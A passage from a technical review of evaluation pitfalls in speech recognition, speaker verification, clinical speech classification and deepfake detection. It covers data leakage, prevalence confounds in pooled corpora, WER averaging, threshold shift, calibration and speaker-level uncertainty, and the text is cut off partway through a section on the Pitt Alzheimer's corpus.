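In corpora of read speech, many people often record the same prompts. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, measured how this affects a recogniser's score. They fine-tuned Parakeet, a public recogniser, on about 950 hours of speech from people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy and Down syndrome. For one version, they held out some recordings from 300 of the training speakers and also tested it on 124 new speakers. The table gives the character error rate, which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words.

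| Speaker and sentence | Fine-tuned | Before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Known speaker, sentence this person recorded in training | 0.75% | 12.90% |
| Known speaker, sentence only others recorded in training | 1.86% | 14.45% |
| Known speaker, new sentence | 5.02% | 9.32% |
| New speaker, known sentence | 2.58% | 16.18% |
| New speaker, new sentence | 6.42% | 9.89% |

For people in the training data, the error on new sentences was nearly seven times the error on sentences they had already recorded, so a test on repeated prompts would badly overstate how well the recogniser handles whatever a user wants to say. Even for new speakers, the error was about 2.5 times higher on new sentences than on known ones. The original Parakeet did worse on the known sentences than on the new ones, so the known sentences weren't inherently easier.

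Some of the difference comes from length, since many repeated prompts are short commands. After Nguyen and colleagues matched the lengths of the recordings, new sentences still had 1.7 times the error of known ones (8.32% against 4.89%). The effect of a familiar speaker is harder to estimate. The held-out recordings come from the same sessions as the training recordings, so a familiar room and microphone may explain part of it.

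This agrees with the German study by Agarwal and Zesch, in which removing shared sentences raised error far more than removing shared speakers. For recognisers, a test with new speakers reading prompts from the training data is therefore only a little better than a random split.

### Recording period

Voices change with age and illness, and laboratories replace their equipment. Training on early recordings and testing on later ones includes these changes in the evaluation, but few speech studies do this. Most of the evidence comes from speaker verification, where the time gap is between enrolment and test.

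*From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) tested a fixed ECAPA-TDNN verifier on recordings of 373 people over 90 days, 118 of whom were recorded for about a year. The EER rose from 9.7% for tests within a day of enrolment to 14.0% after about a year. In a subset recorded in bedrooms or dormitories, with normal noise and the speaker in a normal state, the verifier would reject 16% of genuine speakers within a day and 30% after two to three months. Changes of place or noise therefore can't account for the whole increase.

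Over longer periods, the effects of ageing are harder to separate from those of changing recording conditions. *VoxKnesset* (2026), a corpus of Hebrew parliamentary speeches, covers some speakers for up to 15 years. Even the strongest verifier's EER more than doubled over a 15-year gap. The parliament's recording conditions probably changed as well, and the study couldn't separate the two effects.

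### Leaving out a corpus or collecting a new one

Leave-one-corpus-out evaluation trains on all the available corpora but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each corpus. Lu and colleagues evaluated dementia screening this way and, as a control, gave a classifier only the name of each person's corpus. Its AUC was exactly 0.500, because everyone in the held-out corpus gets the same score and ties count half. Another classifier could recover corpus identity from the speech and language markers with a score of 0.899, but corpus identity was useless for ranking people within a corpus the model had never seen.

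The average over held-out corpora can hide a failure on one of them. The text model that was near chance on one Mandarin corpus had a mean AUC of 0.769. Lu and colleagues also tried a training method that gives extra weight to the training corpus the model handles worst. It reached 0.504 on the hardest held-out corpus, no better than the ordinary method's 0.520. Good performance on the hardest training corpus evidently doesn't guarantee good performance on an unfamiliar one, so an evaluator should report the result for every corpus.

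Developers can also weaken a held-out test by using it to choose between versions of a system. Nguyen and colleagues did this with 41 speakers kept out of training. One entry had an error of 6.09% on these speakers and 7.87% on the organisers' hidden test set. Part of the difference probably comes from the mix of conditions, because reweighting the 41 speakers to match the hidden set raised the error to 6.79%. The hidden set may also contain more of the speakers who are hardest to understand.

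A corpus recorded after the system is finished avoids this problem, which is especially important for recognisers whose developers have tuned them to public test sets. But new recordings don't help if the way participants were recruited reveals the label. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) collected recordings from 67,842 people in Britain, 23,514 of whom had tested positive for COVID-19. With a random split, the AUC for detecting infection was 0.846. Most participants had taken a test because they had symptoms, so symptoms and infection went together much more closely in the study than in the general population. When the researchers matched infected and uninfected people by age, gender and reported symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.619.

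### How pooled corpora give away the label

Clinical corpora are small, so researchers often combine several and split the combined set by speaker. The model is then tested on new speakers from corpora it was trained on. If depression is common in one corpus and rare in another, the model can raise its score by recognising the corpus from the microphone or the language and predicting a higher risk for everyone in the first corpus.

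Polak and colleagues give a formula for how far this can go. Imagine a predictor that knows only which corpus each person comes from, and gives each person that corpus's prevalence as a score. Let P_j be the number of positive cases in corpus j, N_k the number of negative cases in corpus k, and P and N the totals. Then:

corpus-only AUC = (W + T/2) / (P × N)

W is the sum of P_j × N_k over all pairs of corpora in which j has the higher prevalence. T is the same sum over pairs with equal prevalence, including each corpus paired with itself. W therefore counts the comparisons in which the predictor ranks the positive person above the negative one, and T counts the ties.

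Suppose corpus A has 50 positives and 50 negatives, and corpus B has 10 positives and 90 negatives. Together they have 60 positives and 140 negatives, which make 8,400 positive-negative pairs.

| Positive from | Negative from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 50 × 90 = 4,500 | 4,500 |
| A | A | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | 1,250 |
| B | B | 10 × 90 = 900 | 450 |
| B | A | 10 × 50 = 500 | 0 |

The AUC is 6,200 / 8,400, or 0.738, without any use of the voice. A reported AUC of 0.74 on such a pool might therefore reflect a real sign of depression or only a difference between two microphones.

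The same problem appeared earlier in medical imaging. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled chest X-rays from two hospital systems, one with pneumonia in 34.2% of images and the other in 1.2%. Ranking the images by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both systems reached 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the two systems and 0.815 at a third. When the researchers built training sets that differed only in prevalence, a tenfold difference between the two systems raised the pooled score but not the score at the third.

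### Five depression corpora

In October 2026, Polak and colleagues tested whether speech models really have access to this shortcut. They pooled five depression corpora with 590 speakers.

| Corpus | Language | Speakers | Depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | English | 141 | 41 (29%) |
| EATD | Mandarin | 162 | 30 (19%) |
| MPDD-Elderly | Mandarin | 87 | 11 (13%) |
| MPDD-Young | Mandarin | 88 | 10 (11%) |
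| Androids-Read | Italian | 112 | 58 (52%) |

Corpus identity alone gives an AUC of 0.697. By the counts in the table, only 19% of positive-negative pairs come from the same corpus, so a pooled AUC here mostly measures how well a model ranks people from different corpora against each other.

The researchers represented the speech in six ways, using five self-supervised encoders and eGeMAPS, a standard set of 88 hand-designed acoustic features. Even after they set all recordings to the same loudness and sampling rate, a simple classifier could identify the corpus with 97.5% to 99.8% accuracy, compared with 27.5% for always guessing the largest corpus. They then trained and tested depression classifiers in two ways. Pooled cross-validation tested on new speakers from all five corpora, and leave-one-corpus-out cross-validation tested on a whole unseen corpus.

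| Representation | Pooled AUC | AUC with a corpus held out |
|---|---|---|
| eGeMAPS | 0.629 | 0.475 |
| WavLM-Base | 0.675 | 0.467 |
| WavLM-Base+ | 0.680 | 0.472 |
| HuBERT | 0.665 | 0.456 |
| XLS-R | 0.725 | 0.434 |
| mHuBERT-147 | 0.681 | 0.461 |

On an unseen corpus, every classifier did slightly worse than guessing. The predictor given only the corpus would beat the modestly encouraging pooled scores of five of the six classifiers. A developer who chose an encoder by pooled AUC would have picked XLS-R, which had the worst score on the unseen corpus.

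A gap between the two columns could come from the models using prevalence, but it could also come from the unseen corpus's unfamiliar language, task and equipment. Polak and colleagues therefore ran two experiments to test the effect of prevalence alone.

In the first experiment, they shuffled the depression labels within each corpus. This destroys any link between a person's voice and diagnosis but keeps each corpus's prevalence, so any remaining advantage of pooled testing must come from somewhere else. They repeated this for three sets of corpora and averaged the results over four encoders:

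| Corpora | Speakers | Corpus-only AUC | Pooled minus held-out AUC after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mandarin | 337 | 0.567 | 0.003 |
| With DAIC-WOZ added | 478 | 0.621 | 0.023 |
| With Androids-Read added | 590 | 0.697 | 0.060 |

The advantage grows with the corpus-only AUC, as expected if models exploit prevalence. The researchers did not estimate how fast it grows, and three overlapping sets of corpora are too few to do so.

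In the other experiment, they removed speakers until every corpus had a prevalence of 19%, which lowered the corpus-only AUC to 0.501. This left only 454 speakers, so they also drew a control sample of 455 with the original prevalences. The figures are pooled AUC minus held-out AUC.

| Data | eGeMAPS | WavLM-Base |
|---|---|---|
| All 590 speakers | 0.113 | 0.206 |
| 455 speakers, original prevalences | 0.102 | 0.209 |
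| 454 speakers, equal prevalences | −0.032 | 0.023 |
| All speakers, reweighted in training | 0.052 | 0.194 |

Making the sample smaller changed almost nothing, while equalising prevalence removed most of the gap. This is the best evidence in the study that prevalence matters. The intervals around the two equalised figures are wide and include zero (for WavLM-Base, from −0.067 to 0.115), so the gap may have closed or only narrowed. Reweighting the training data so that every corpus had the same effective prevalence would be more convenient, because it discards no one's data, but it only halved the gap for eGeMAPS and hardly changed it for WavLM-Base.

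The two experiments give different estimates of the leak. Shuffling the labels left a gap of 0.060, while equalising removed 0.145 for eGeMAPS and 0.183 for WavLM-Base. Shuffled labels add noise to the training data, which may stop a classifier from making full use of prevalence, so 0.060 is probably an underestimate. Neither experiment measures exactly how much of a pooled score comes from the corpus.

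Polak and colleagues also warn against subtracting the corpus-only AUC from a model's AUC, or treating the corpus-only AUC as a ceiling, because a model can combine corpus identity with real signs of depression or not use corpus identity at all. The pooled and held-out classifiers also weighted their training data differently. The pooled ones balanced depressed and healthy people overall, while the held-out ones gave each corpus equal weight and balanced the classes within it, so the difference between their scores mixes several effects. English and Italian each appear in only one corpus, so the effect of language can't be separated from that of the corpus. The two MPDD corpora have only 21 depressed speakers between them. The encoders were frozen, so fine-tuned systems may behave differently.

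An evaluator with a pooled dataset can compute the corpus-only AUC before training anything, using the counts of positives and negatives in each corpus. Calculating a separate AUC within each corpus also helps, because differences in prevalence between corpora can't affect it. With only ten positives in a corpus, the within-corpus AUC will be very noisy. It can also still be affected by artefacts inside a corpus, such as a difference in silence between patients and volunteers, which need their own controls.

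### Recording the same people under several labels

Equalising prevalence corrects a confound after the data exist, but choosing speakers carefully can prevent it. The TidyLang Challenge does this for language identification with Tidy-X, its dataset of multilingual speakers. Memorising a speaker's voice is not enough for a system to identify which of that person's languages is being spoken.

Speakers who recorded more than one language are rare. *TidyVoice* (2026) drew its dataset from Common Voice and found about 4,500 suitable multilingual speakers there, compared with more than 212,000 who recorded one language. The TidyLang Challenge's *Challenge Task* lists 3,666 of the multilingual speakers for training and 808 for validation, with 457 hours of speech in 40 languages.

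If test speakers also appeared in training, a system could still use part of the shortcut, because recognising a voice narrows the choice to a few languages. According to the Mozilla Data Collective, the final evaluation set has different speakers and recordings. The organisers also forbid participants to train on any other Common Voice data, which could include the test speakers.

The challenge has two tasks. In the first, the system identifies which of its 35 training languages an utterance is in. Macro accuracy gives each language equal weight. In the second, the system determines whether two recordings are in the same language, using 40 languages absent from training.

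| System | Macro accuracy, 35 trained languages | EER, 40 untrained languages |
|---|---|---|
| Official baseline | 40.3% | 34.7% |
| ECAPA-TDNN pretrained on language identification | 86.0% | 17.1% |
| Winning system | 96.8% | 3.1% |

The middle row comes from *Spoken Language Identification with Pre-trained Models and Margin Loss*. *LLM-Based Language Verification and Multimodal Ensemble for Spoken Language Recognition* (Olev and Alumäe, 2026) describes the winning system. For the untrained languages, it combines acoustic evidence with the output of a large language model given several automatic transcripts of both recordings. Transcripts keep the words but very little of the voice, so the language model can hardly use the speaker shortcut.

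These scores show that systems can identify languages well even when they can't infer the language from who is speaking. Measuring how much the usual corpora inflate scores would require testing the same systems on comparable recordings of people who each speak only one language. Some of the 40 "untrained" languages may also be among the 107 that the ECAPA-TDNN encoder had already learned to distinguish. The rules allow this for public pretrained models.

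Speaker verifiers often do worse when they were trained on another language, but the usual tests change the speakers along with the language. In *Disentangling Speaker and Language Effects in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification for Iberian Languages*, Buitrago and Hernando (2026) used bilingual speakers to separate the two effects. They measured how much less useful training data in one language was than data in the other, with zero meaning that the language made no difference.

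| Language pair | Bilingual speakers | Different speakers per language | Same speakers in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish–Catalan | 300 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Spanish–Galician | 21 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Spanish–Portuguese | 40 | 2.15 | 1.47 |
| Spanish–Basque | 64 | 1.41 | 1.55 |

Using the same people reduced the measured effect of language by about 30% to 40% for three pairs but did not reduce it for Basque. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from language, although 21 Galician speakers are too few to say much about the Galician pair.

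Illness is harder to separate from the speaker. For depression, a team could record the same people during an episode and again after recovery, with the same equipment, so that each voice appears under both labels. Patients don't recover from Parkinson's disease, but researchers can still record them and healthy volunteers in the same rooms and the same weeks, with the same ratio of patients to volunteers at every site.

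## Error rates, thresholds and uncertainty

Even when the data are carefully split into training and test sets, the usual scores can be misleading, especially when utterances are short or come from another corpus.

### Word error rate on short references

A single error weighs heavily in a short utterance, but its effect on the error rate for a whole test set depends on how the evaluator averages. Suppose a test has 90 utterances of 20 words and 10 utterances of two words, and the recogniser inserts one word in each. The error rate is 5% for each long utterance and 50% for each short one. Dividing total errors by total words gives about 5.5% for the test set, while averaging the utterances' error rates gives 9.5%.

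| Way of averaging | Calculation | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled: all errors over all words | 100 / (90 × 20 + 10 × 2) | 5.5% |
| Mean of the utterances' own rates | (90 × 5% + 10 × 50%) / 100 | 9.5% |

Moore and Li (2026), in *Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes*, write the two rates for n utterances, where utterance i has e_i errors and N_i reference words, as:

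pooled = Σ e_i / Σ N_i

mean = (1/n) × Σ (e_i / N_i)

The pooled rate weights every word equally, while the mean weights every utterance equally. In the example, the ten short utterances hold only 1.1% of the words. If the recogniser got both words wrong in all ten, the pooled WER would rise only from 5.5% to 6.0%, while the mean would rise to 14.5%. A pooled WER can therefore be low for a voice assistant that fails on every short command. However, a few harmless errors in very short utterances can dominate the mean. Reporting short utterances on a separate line avoids both problems.

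*Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) gives an example in which a recogniser wrote "yep" where the human transcriber had written "yup". This counted as a word error rate of 100%. Counting characters instead of words would give 33%.

In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) measured WER for each utterance. They ran seven recognisers, four of them versions of Whisper, on recordings of company earnings calls and chose 3,611 segments on which the recognisers tended to disagree. The WER distribution peaks at 100% and its multiples, which they attribute to the many segments with only a few words in the reference. With a one-word reference, WER can only be 0%, 100%, 200% and so on.

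### Invented words

A WER of 100% can come from a harmless error or from output unrelated to the speech. Transcribing the single-word utterance "yup" as "yep" scores 100%. Whisper large-v3 also scored 100% when it transcribed "ripped ocean jumper" as "Thank you", an example from *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025).

For HALAS, paid annotators listened to each segment and marked any words in the seven transcripts that matched nothing in the sound. The WERs of transcripts with and without invented words overlapped widely. Some transcripts with invented words had a WER as low as 6.25%, or one wrong word in sixteen. Barański and colleagues tested how well WER and similar text measures could pick out the transcripts with invented words, and most of the measures reached an AUC between 0.7 and 0.8. Inventions are also hard to spot by reading,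 because on average 55% of them came from the ten phrases a recogniser invented most often, such as "okay" and "thank you". Nearly a third of the transcripts contained invented words, but the team had chosen difficult segments, so ordinary use should produce far fewer.

A separate measure of invented text adds information that WER lacks. Atwany and colleagues define the hallucination error rate (HER) as the share of utterances whose transcript contains invented content. They had a language model, GPT-4o mini, compare each transcript with the reference and decide. Some of their results:

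| Recogniser | Test recordings | WER | HER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | Audiobooks | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Medical conversations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 | US Supreme Court | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Conversations of celebrities | 15.5% | 7.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Conversations of celebrities | 43.4% | 6.2% |

Whisper has almost the same WER on the medical and court recordings, but the language model flagged invented text more than three times as often in the court transcripts. On the celebrity conversations, wav2vec 2.0 makes nearly three times as many word errors as Whisper but invents text slightly less often. Utterance length may explain some of the difference between corpora, because HER counts utterances that contain invented text, and a recogniser has more chances to invent something in a long utterance.

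HER also depends on the accuracy of its judge. GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator in 60% of the cases that Atwany and colleagues checked, while two humans agreed with each other in 71%. In HALAS, which used annotators' marks as the standard, only 30% of the Whisper transcripts that GPT-4o mini flagged contained invented words, and it flagged 63% of all the transcripts that did. Evaluators who use such a judge should have people check a sample of its decisions.

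Missing output needs its own count too. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested Gemini on 100 clips recorded with other people talking nearby. Gemini returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of them, and these were scored as empty transcripts. Its WER on the other 33 was 40.3%. If the clips were about equally long, its overall WER was about 80%, mostly because of the missing transcripts.

### Transcription rules on a new corpus

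Changing corpus often changes the transcription rules, which can raise WER even when the recogniser identifies words just as well. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger, 2026) compared two reference transcripts of the same audio, one with every hesitation and false start and one with only the intended words. The two differed by 3.7% WER on TED-LIUM, a corpus of talks, and by 12.1% on the AMI meetings. A recogniser that transcribed every intended word correctly but left out every hesitation and false start would therefore get a WER of about 12% against a full transcript of AMI. Whisper's WER on TED-LIUM was 5.7% or 7.3% depending on the reference, although it lost 3.8% of the intended words in both cases.

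Numbers cause similar problems. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, tested the text-cleaning software that OpenAI published with Whisper, which many evaluators use. For English, it turns the reference "It's twelve twenty-five" into "it is 1225" and the correct output "It's 12:25" into "it is 12 25", which gives a perfect transcript a WER of 66%. For other languages, the software doesn't convert numbers. On the Polish recordings in the VoxPopuli corpus, Whisper had a lower WER with a prompt to write numbers as words (7.52%) than without it (7.85%), because the reference also used words. After the numbers on both sides were converted to digits, Whisper did better without the prompt (6.97%) than with it (7.23%).

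These rules don't always change the ranking. When *Beyond Word Error Rate* applied the same English software to its recordings of quiet speech, every system's WER fell by 1.0 to 3.8 points, but their ranking hardly changed. But a cross-corpus test compares one system's scores on two corpora with different rules, so a shift of a few points caused by the rules can be mistaken for a loss of accuracy.

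McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, scored recognisers against several transcripts in different styles and concluded that published WERs probably overstate content errors substantially. *asr_eval* (2026) uses a more compact method: the annotator lists acceptable variants, such as "10" or "ten", inside one reference and marks optional words. Both methods take extra work, though less for short utterances, where one disputed spelling also has a larger effect on WER.

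### A threshold carried to a new corpus

An evaluator needs the labels of the test recordings to find the EER threshold of a detector or verifier. A bank that installs a deepfake detector has no labels for future calls, so it has to fix the threshold beforehand.

Suppose a detector gives higher scores to speech that seems more likely to be fake. Scores for genuine speech are centred on 0 and scores for spoofed speech on 3, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. At a threshold of 1.5, the detector flags 6.7% of genuine recordings (false alarms) and lets through 6.7% of spoofed ones (misses), so the EER is 6.7%. On a new corpus, a different microphone raises every score by 1:

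| | Genuine centre | Spoofed centre | EER | False alarms at 1.5 | Misses at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old corpus | 0 | 3 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| New corpus | 1 | 4 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 0.6% |

The EER is the same because the best threshold has moved to 2.5. The bank still uses a threshold of 1.5, so it now treats nearly a third of its genuine callers as fakes. AUC would not reveal the shift either, because the detector still ranks the recordings in the same order.

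Zhou and Wang (2026) prove in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* that changing the scores without changing their order, such as by multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the achievable pairs of error rates the same. This is because every threshold on the old scores has a counterpart on the new ones that accepts exactly the same recordings.

They also measured the effect on a real detector, trained on ASVspoof 2019. They fixed its threshold on a test set from that corpus, where its EER was 0.21%, and applied the same threshold to two other test sets. The last column shows the average of the two error rates at that threshold.

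| Test corpus | EER | Genuine speech rejected | Fakes accepted | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | 11.2% | 78.7% | 0.3% | 39.5% |
| ASVspoof 2021 (part) | 7.9% | 33.9% | 0.2% | 17.1% |

With the best possible threshold for In-the-Wild, the average error would be about 11%. The other 28 percentage points come from a misplaced threshold.

Zhou and Wang tried seven ways to repair the scores using unlabelled recordings from the new corpus, and none helped reliably. One method treats the quarter of recordings with the most genuine-looking scores as genuine and the quarter with the least genuine-looking scores as fake, then rescales the scores to fit. It lowered the average error on In-the-Wild to 24.4%. But 96% of the ASVspoof 2021 recordings are fake, so most of the quarter treated as genuine was fake too, and the rescaled detector accepted everything. Zhou and Wang recommend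 reporting both error rates at a threshold fixed on the old corpus, alongside the EER. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, go further and advise against EER and AUC for any system that has to make a yes-or-no decision.

### Calibrated scores

Calibration turns a raw score into a statement about evidence, usually a log-likelihood ratio ℓ. This is the logarithm of how many times more probable the recording would be if it were fake than if it were genuine. A value of 0 favours neither, and log 3 means the evidence favours a fake by 3 to 1. As Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, explain, the user can then set the threshold without looking at test data:

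threshold = log (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) + log (share of genuine speech / share of fakes)

If 1 call in 100 is fake and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is log(0.1 × 99), or about 2.3, so the evidence must favour a fake by roughly 10 to 1.

For the invented detector, the correct formula is ℓ = 3 × score − 4.5 on the old corpus and ℓ = 3 × score − 7.5 on the new one. If nobody updates the formula, the detector overstates the evidence for a fake by a factor of e³, or about 20, on every call.

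The measure C_llr records such mistakes:

C_llr = ½ × [mean over fakes of log₂(1 + e^(−ℓ)) + mean over genuine speech of log₂(1 + e^ℓ)]

A perfect detector has a C_llr of 0, and one that always returns ℓ = 0 has a C_llr of 1. Above 1, the scores are worse than no scores. In *WeDefense* (2026), a toolkit for detecting fake audio, one detector had a C_llr of 1.28 on the evaluation part of ASVspoof 5, and calibration on the development part lowered it to 0.56. On the development part, the calibrated detector got 0.08. Some of that difference comes from harder recordings in the evaluation part, and some probably from a calibration that didn't carry over. Calibration needs recordings like those the system will be used on, and the evaluator of a new corpus often doesn't have them.

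### Duration-dependent calibration

Clip length shifts scores much as a new microphone does. A speaker verifier might give a typical same-speaker pair a score of 0.7 with ten seconds of speech and 0.5 with one second, so a single threshold can't suit both. Researchers have included duration in calibration since at least 2013. *The Intelligent Voice 2016 Speaker Recognition System* (2016) describes a very simple way to do this. The best threshold changed with the length of the test clip, so the developers added −0.2 × √t to each score, where t is the length in seconds. This lowers the score of a one-second clip by 0.2 and that of a 25-second clip by 1.0.

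Later systems use more information. *The IDLAB VoxSRC-20 Submission* (2020) uses the file's length and the number of frames in which software detects speech. *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge* (2026) combines the logarithms of both durations with noise levels and the size of the embeddings.

The gains have been modest and uneven. *Quality Measures for Speaker Verification with Short Utterances* (2019) tested older verifiers on clips cut at random to between 2 and 20 seconds and found that its proposed quality measures were a better guide to reliability than duration alone. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021) compared several ways to represent duration in the calibration step. Only sorting clips into duration bins helped on one group of test sets, and it made results worse on another.

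*AMECxSV* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent evidence, from 922,640 trials with 161 speakers. For a single verifier, adding duration to ordinary calibration changed the EER only from 3.60% to 3.58% and left C_llr at 0.14. One measure of detection cost at a fixed threshold worsened from 0.42 to 0.54. Combining six verifiers gave an EER of 2.15%. Adding the two durations to the calibration lowered it to 2.06%, and also adding whether the languages matched lowered it to 1.85%.

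For trials whose shorter recording lasted under three seconds, the full version improved C_llr from 0.13 to 0.11, but the EER rose from 2.62% to 2.71%. This is roughly what one should expect, because a duration correction changes the scores of clips of the same length by about the same amount, so it can't alter their order. It can put short and long clips on a common scale, which helps a service that receives both.

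### Uncertainty from speakers and training runs

Evaluators usually use the bootstrap to put an interval around a score. They draw a new test set at random from the old one, with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all. They recalculate the score, repeat this about 1,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

What they draw should be speakers, with all their clips. Clips from one person share a voice, an accent and usually a microphone, so the system tends to get many of them right or many of them wrong together. If each of k speakers contributes m clips, and the results of two clips by the same speaker have a correlation of ρ, the clips are worth about

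k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 20 speakers, 100 clips each and a correlation of only 0.1, the 2,000 clips are worth about 183. An interval based on 2,000 independent clips would be 3.3 times too narrow.

When Wei and colleagues resampled trials, the two EERs of 2.15% and 1.85% each had a margin of ±0.03 points, so the improvement seemed almost exact. When they resampled enrolment speakers, the 0.30-point improvement had an interval from 0.08 to 0.51, so it is probably real but could be very small. For speech recognition, *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) reports an interval about 40% wider than the ordinary bootstrap's after allowing for dependence between utterances.

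Bootstrap resampling can't add speakers to a test set. One of Moore and Li's Tibetan test sets has 3,894 utterances, all by the same person. Resampling them would give a narrow interval that describes only how well the recogniser performs on that person's speech. Liu, Spence and Prud'hommeaux (2023), in *Investigating data partitioning strategies for crosslinguistic low-resource ASR evaluation*, held out one speaker at a time in three small corpora. The gap between the easiest and the hardest speaker was 12.7 points of WER in Iban and 54.7 in Fongbe.

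Liu and colleagues conclude that random splits are better for such small corpora, because their results varied much less and had about the same average as the results for all held-out speakers. That may be true for their recognisers, an older type whose language model was trained on separate texts, but random splits greatly inflated the scores in several of the studies described above. Holding out each speaker in turn takes longer but gives both the average and the spread.

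The training run also adds uncertainty. Ferrer and colleagues distinguish between evaluating a finished system and evaluating a method. For a finished system, resampling the test speakers is enough. To show that a method such as training on shorter crops is better, the evaluator needs several training runs with different random seeds and, ideally, different training data. The evaluator then bootstraps the test set for each run and pools all the results into one interval.

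### Uncertainty about new corpora

For a claim about untested corpora, the sample size is the number of corpora tested. Ten thousand clips from one outside corpus give a precise estimate for that corpus but little evidence about the next one, which will have different microphones and speaker recruitment.

If a detector stays under 10% error on all five outside corpora in a test, it could still exceed that error rate on up to 45% of all corpora, at the 95% confidence level, even if the five were a random sample. A detector that fails that often would still pass all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). If it passed on ten corpora, the limit would be 26%. Test corpora are never a random sample, because researchers use the ones that are public, so the true uncertainty is larger.

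### A model results table

The table below uses invented numbers to show how a report on a deepfake detector could present its results. The threshold is 1.5 in every row and comes from the training corpus's development data. The intervals come from resampling speakers.

| Test set | Speakers | Clips | Share of fakes | EER (95% interval) | False alarms at 1.5 | Misses at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
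| Training corpus, new speakers, full length | 120 | 6,000 | 50% | 6.7% (5.1–8.5) | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Same recordings, cut to 1 s | 120 | 6,000 | 50% | 15.9% (13.2–18.8) | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Corpus B, full length | 40 | 2,400 | 30% | 6.7% (3.9–10.4) | 30.9% | 0.6% |
| Corpus B, cut to 1 s | 40 | 2,400 | 30% | 15.9% (11.6–21.0) | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| Corpus C, full length | 25 | 900 | 60% | 11.5% (6.4–17.8) | 2.3% | 34.5% |

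The text beside the table should give the number of training runs, the padding, and how the evaluator measured clip length. For a recogniser, the last three columns would hold the pooled WER with its interval, the mean WER per utterance, and the share of transcripts that are empty or contain invented words. In that case, the text would also name the text-cleaning software and each corpus's transcription rules.

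The detector's EER is as good on corpus B as on its home corpus, but on B it flags nearly a third of genuine speakers as fake. A small labelled sample from B might be enough to reset the threshold. On corpus C, the same threshold lets through a third of the fakes. The EER is also higher on C, but with 25 speakers its interval includes 6.7%, so the detector may or may not be worse at telling the two classes apart there. Recordings from more speakers would help settle this.

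## Checking whether a score rests on silence, noise or recording conditions

A detector can have a low EER with a narrow confidence interval and still separate the classes by the silence at the ends of the files. To check for this, an evaluator can give the system input that should not contain the answer, remove the suspected cue from the recordings, or add a cue and see how the system responds.

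### Input that should not contain the answer

The simplest control, which needs no speech model, is to measure one suspicious property of each recording, train a small classifier on that number alone, and score the classifier on the usual test set. If the property is unrelated to the label, the EER should be about 50%.

Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, tested whether the silence before speech could distinguish real from synthetic voices in ASVspoof 2019. They gave a classifier only the duration of that silence, and its EER on the evaluation set was 15.1%. The classifier could separate the two because developers of speech synthesisers usually trim the silence from their training recordings, so synthetic voices begin at once, while a person reading into a microphone takes a moment to start.

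On the development set, the same classifier had an EER of 31%. The two sets contain fakes from different synthesisers, and more of the fakes in the evaluation set begin with very little silence. An evaluator who checked only the development set would have underestimated the problem.

Researchers still train on this corpus. In November 2026, Elabid and Arar trained a simple classifier on the silence at both ends of each file. Its EER on the same corpus was 18.8% or 23.4%, depending on the volume threshold for silence. On In-the-Wild, its EER was 49% to 58%, no better than guessing. The fakes there have more leading silence than the genuine recordings (a median of 0.24 seconds against none), which is the reverse of the pattern in the training corpus.

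These classifiers prove that the cue is available, but a given detector may not use it. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Subspace Projection*, looked for it inside self-supervised encoders:

1. They recorded which neurons respond most consistently to genuine speech and which to fakes. The difference gives a direction that separates the two classes.
2. They did the same for silent frames and frames with speech.
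3. They calculated how much of the direction that separates genuine from fake speech lies along the one that separates silence from speech.

In XLS-R, before any training on deepfakes, the overlap was about 14% on the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set and 0.3% on In-the-Wild. Fine-tuning on ASVspoof 2019 raised it to 30% and 10%. In a version trained on a large collection of deepfake data, the overlap was still 22% on the evaluation set. Some of the test sets share data with that collection, but more data evidently didn't remove the dependence.

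#### Alzheimer's disease and the Pitt corpus

The best-known clinical case concerns the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection for detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech, in which people describe a drawing to an interviewer. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) used the transcripts' time stamps to separate the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech and the silence. They joined the silent pieces and fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on the first 35 seconds.

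For comparison, they used a Mandarin corpus with the same task, along with two challenge datasets, ADReSS and ADReSSo. The challenge organisers had built both datasets from Pitt recordings after removing noise and equalising the volume. The table gives accuracy.

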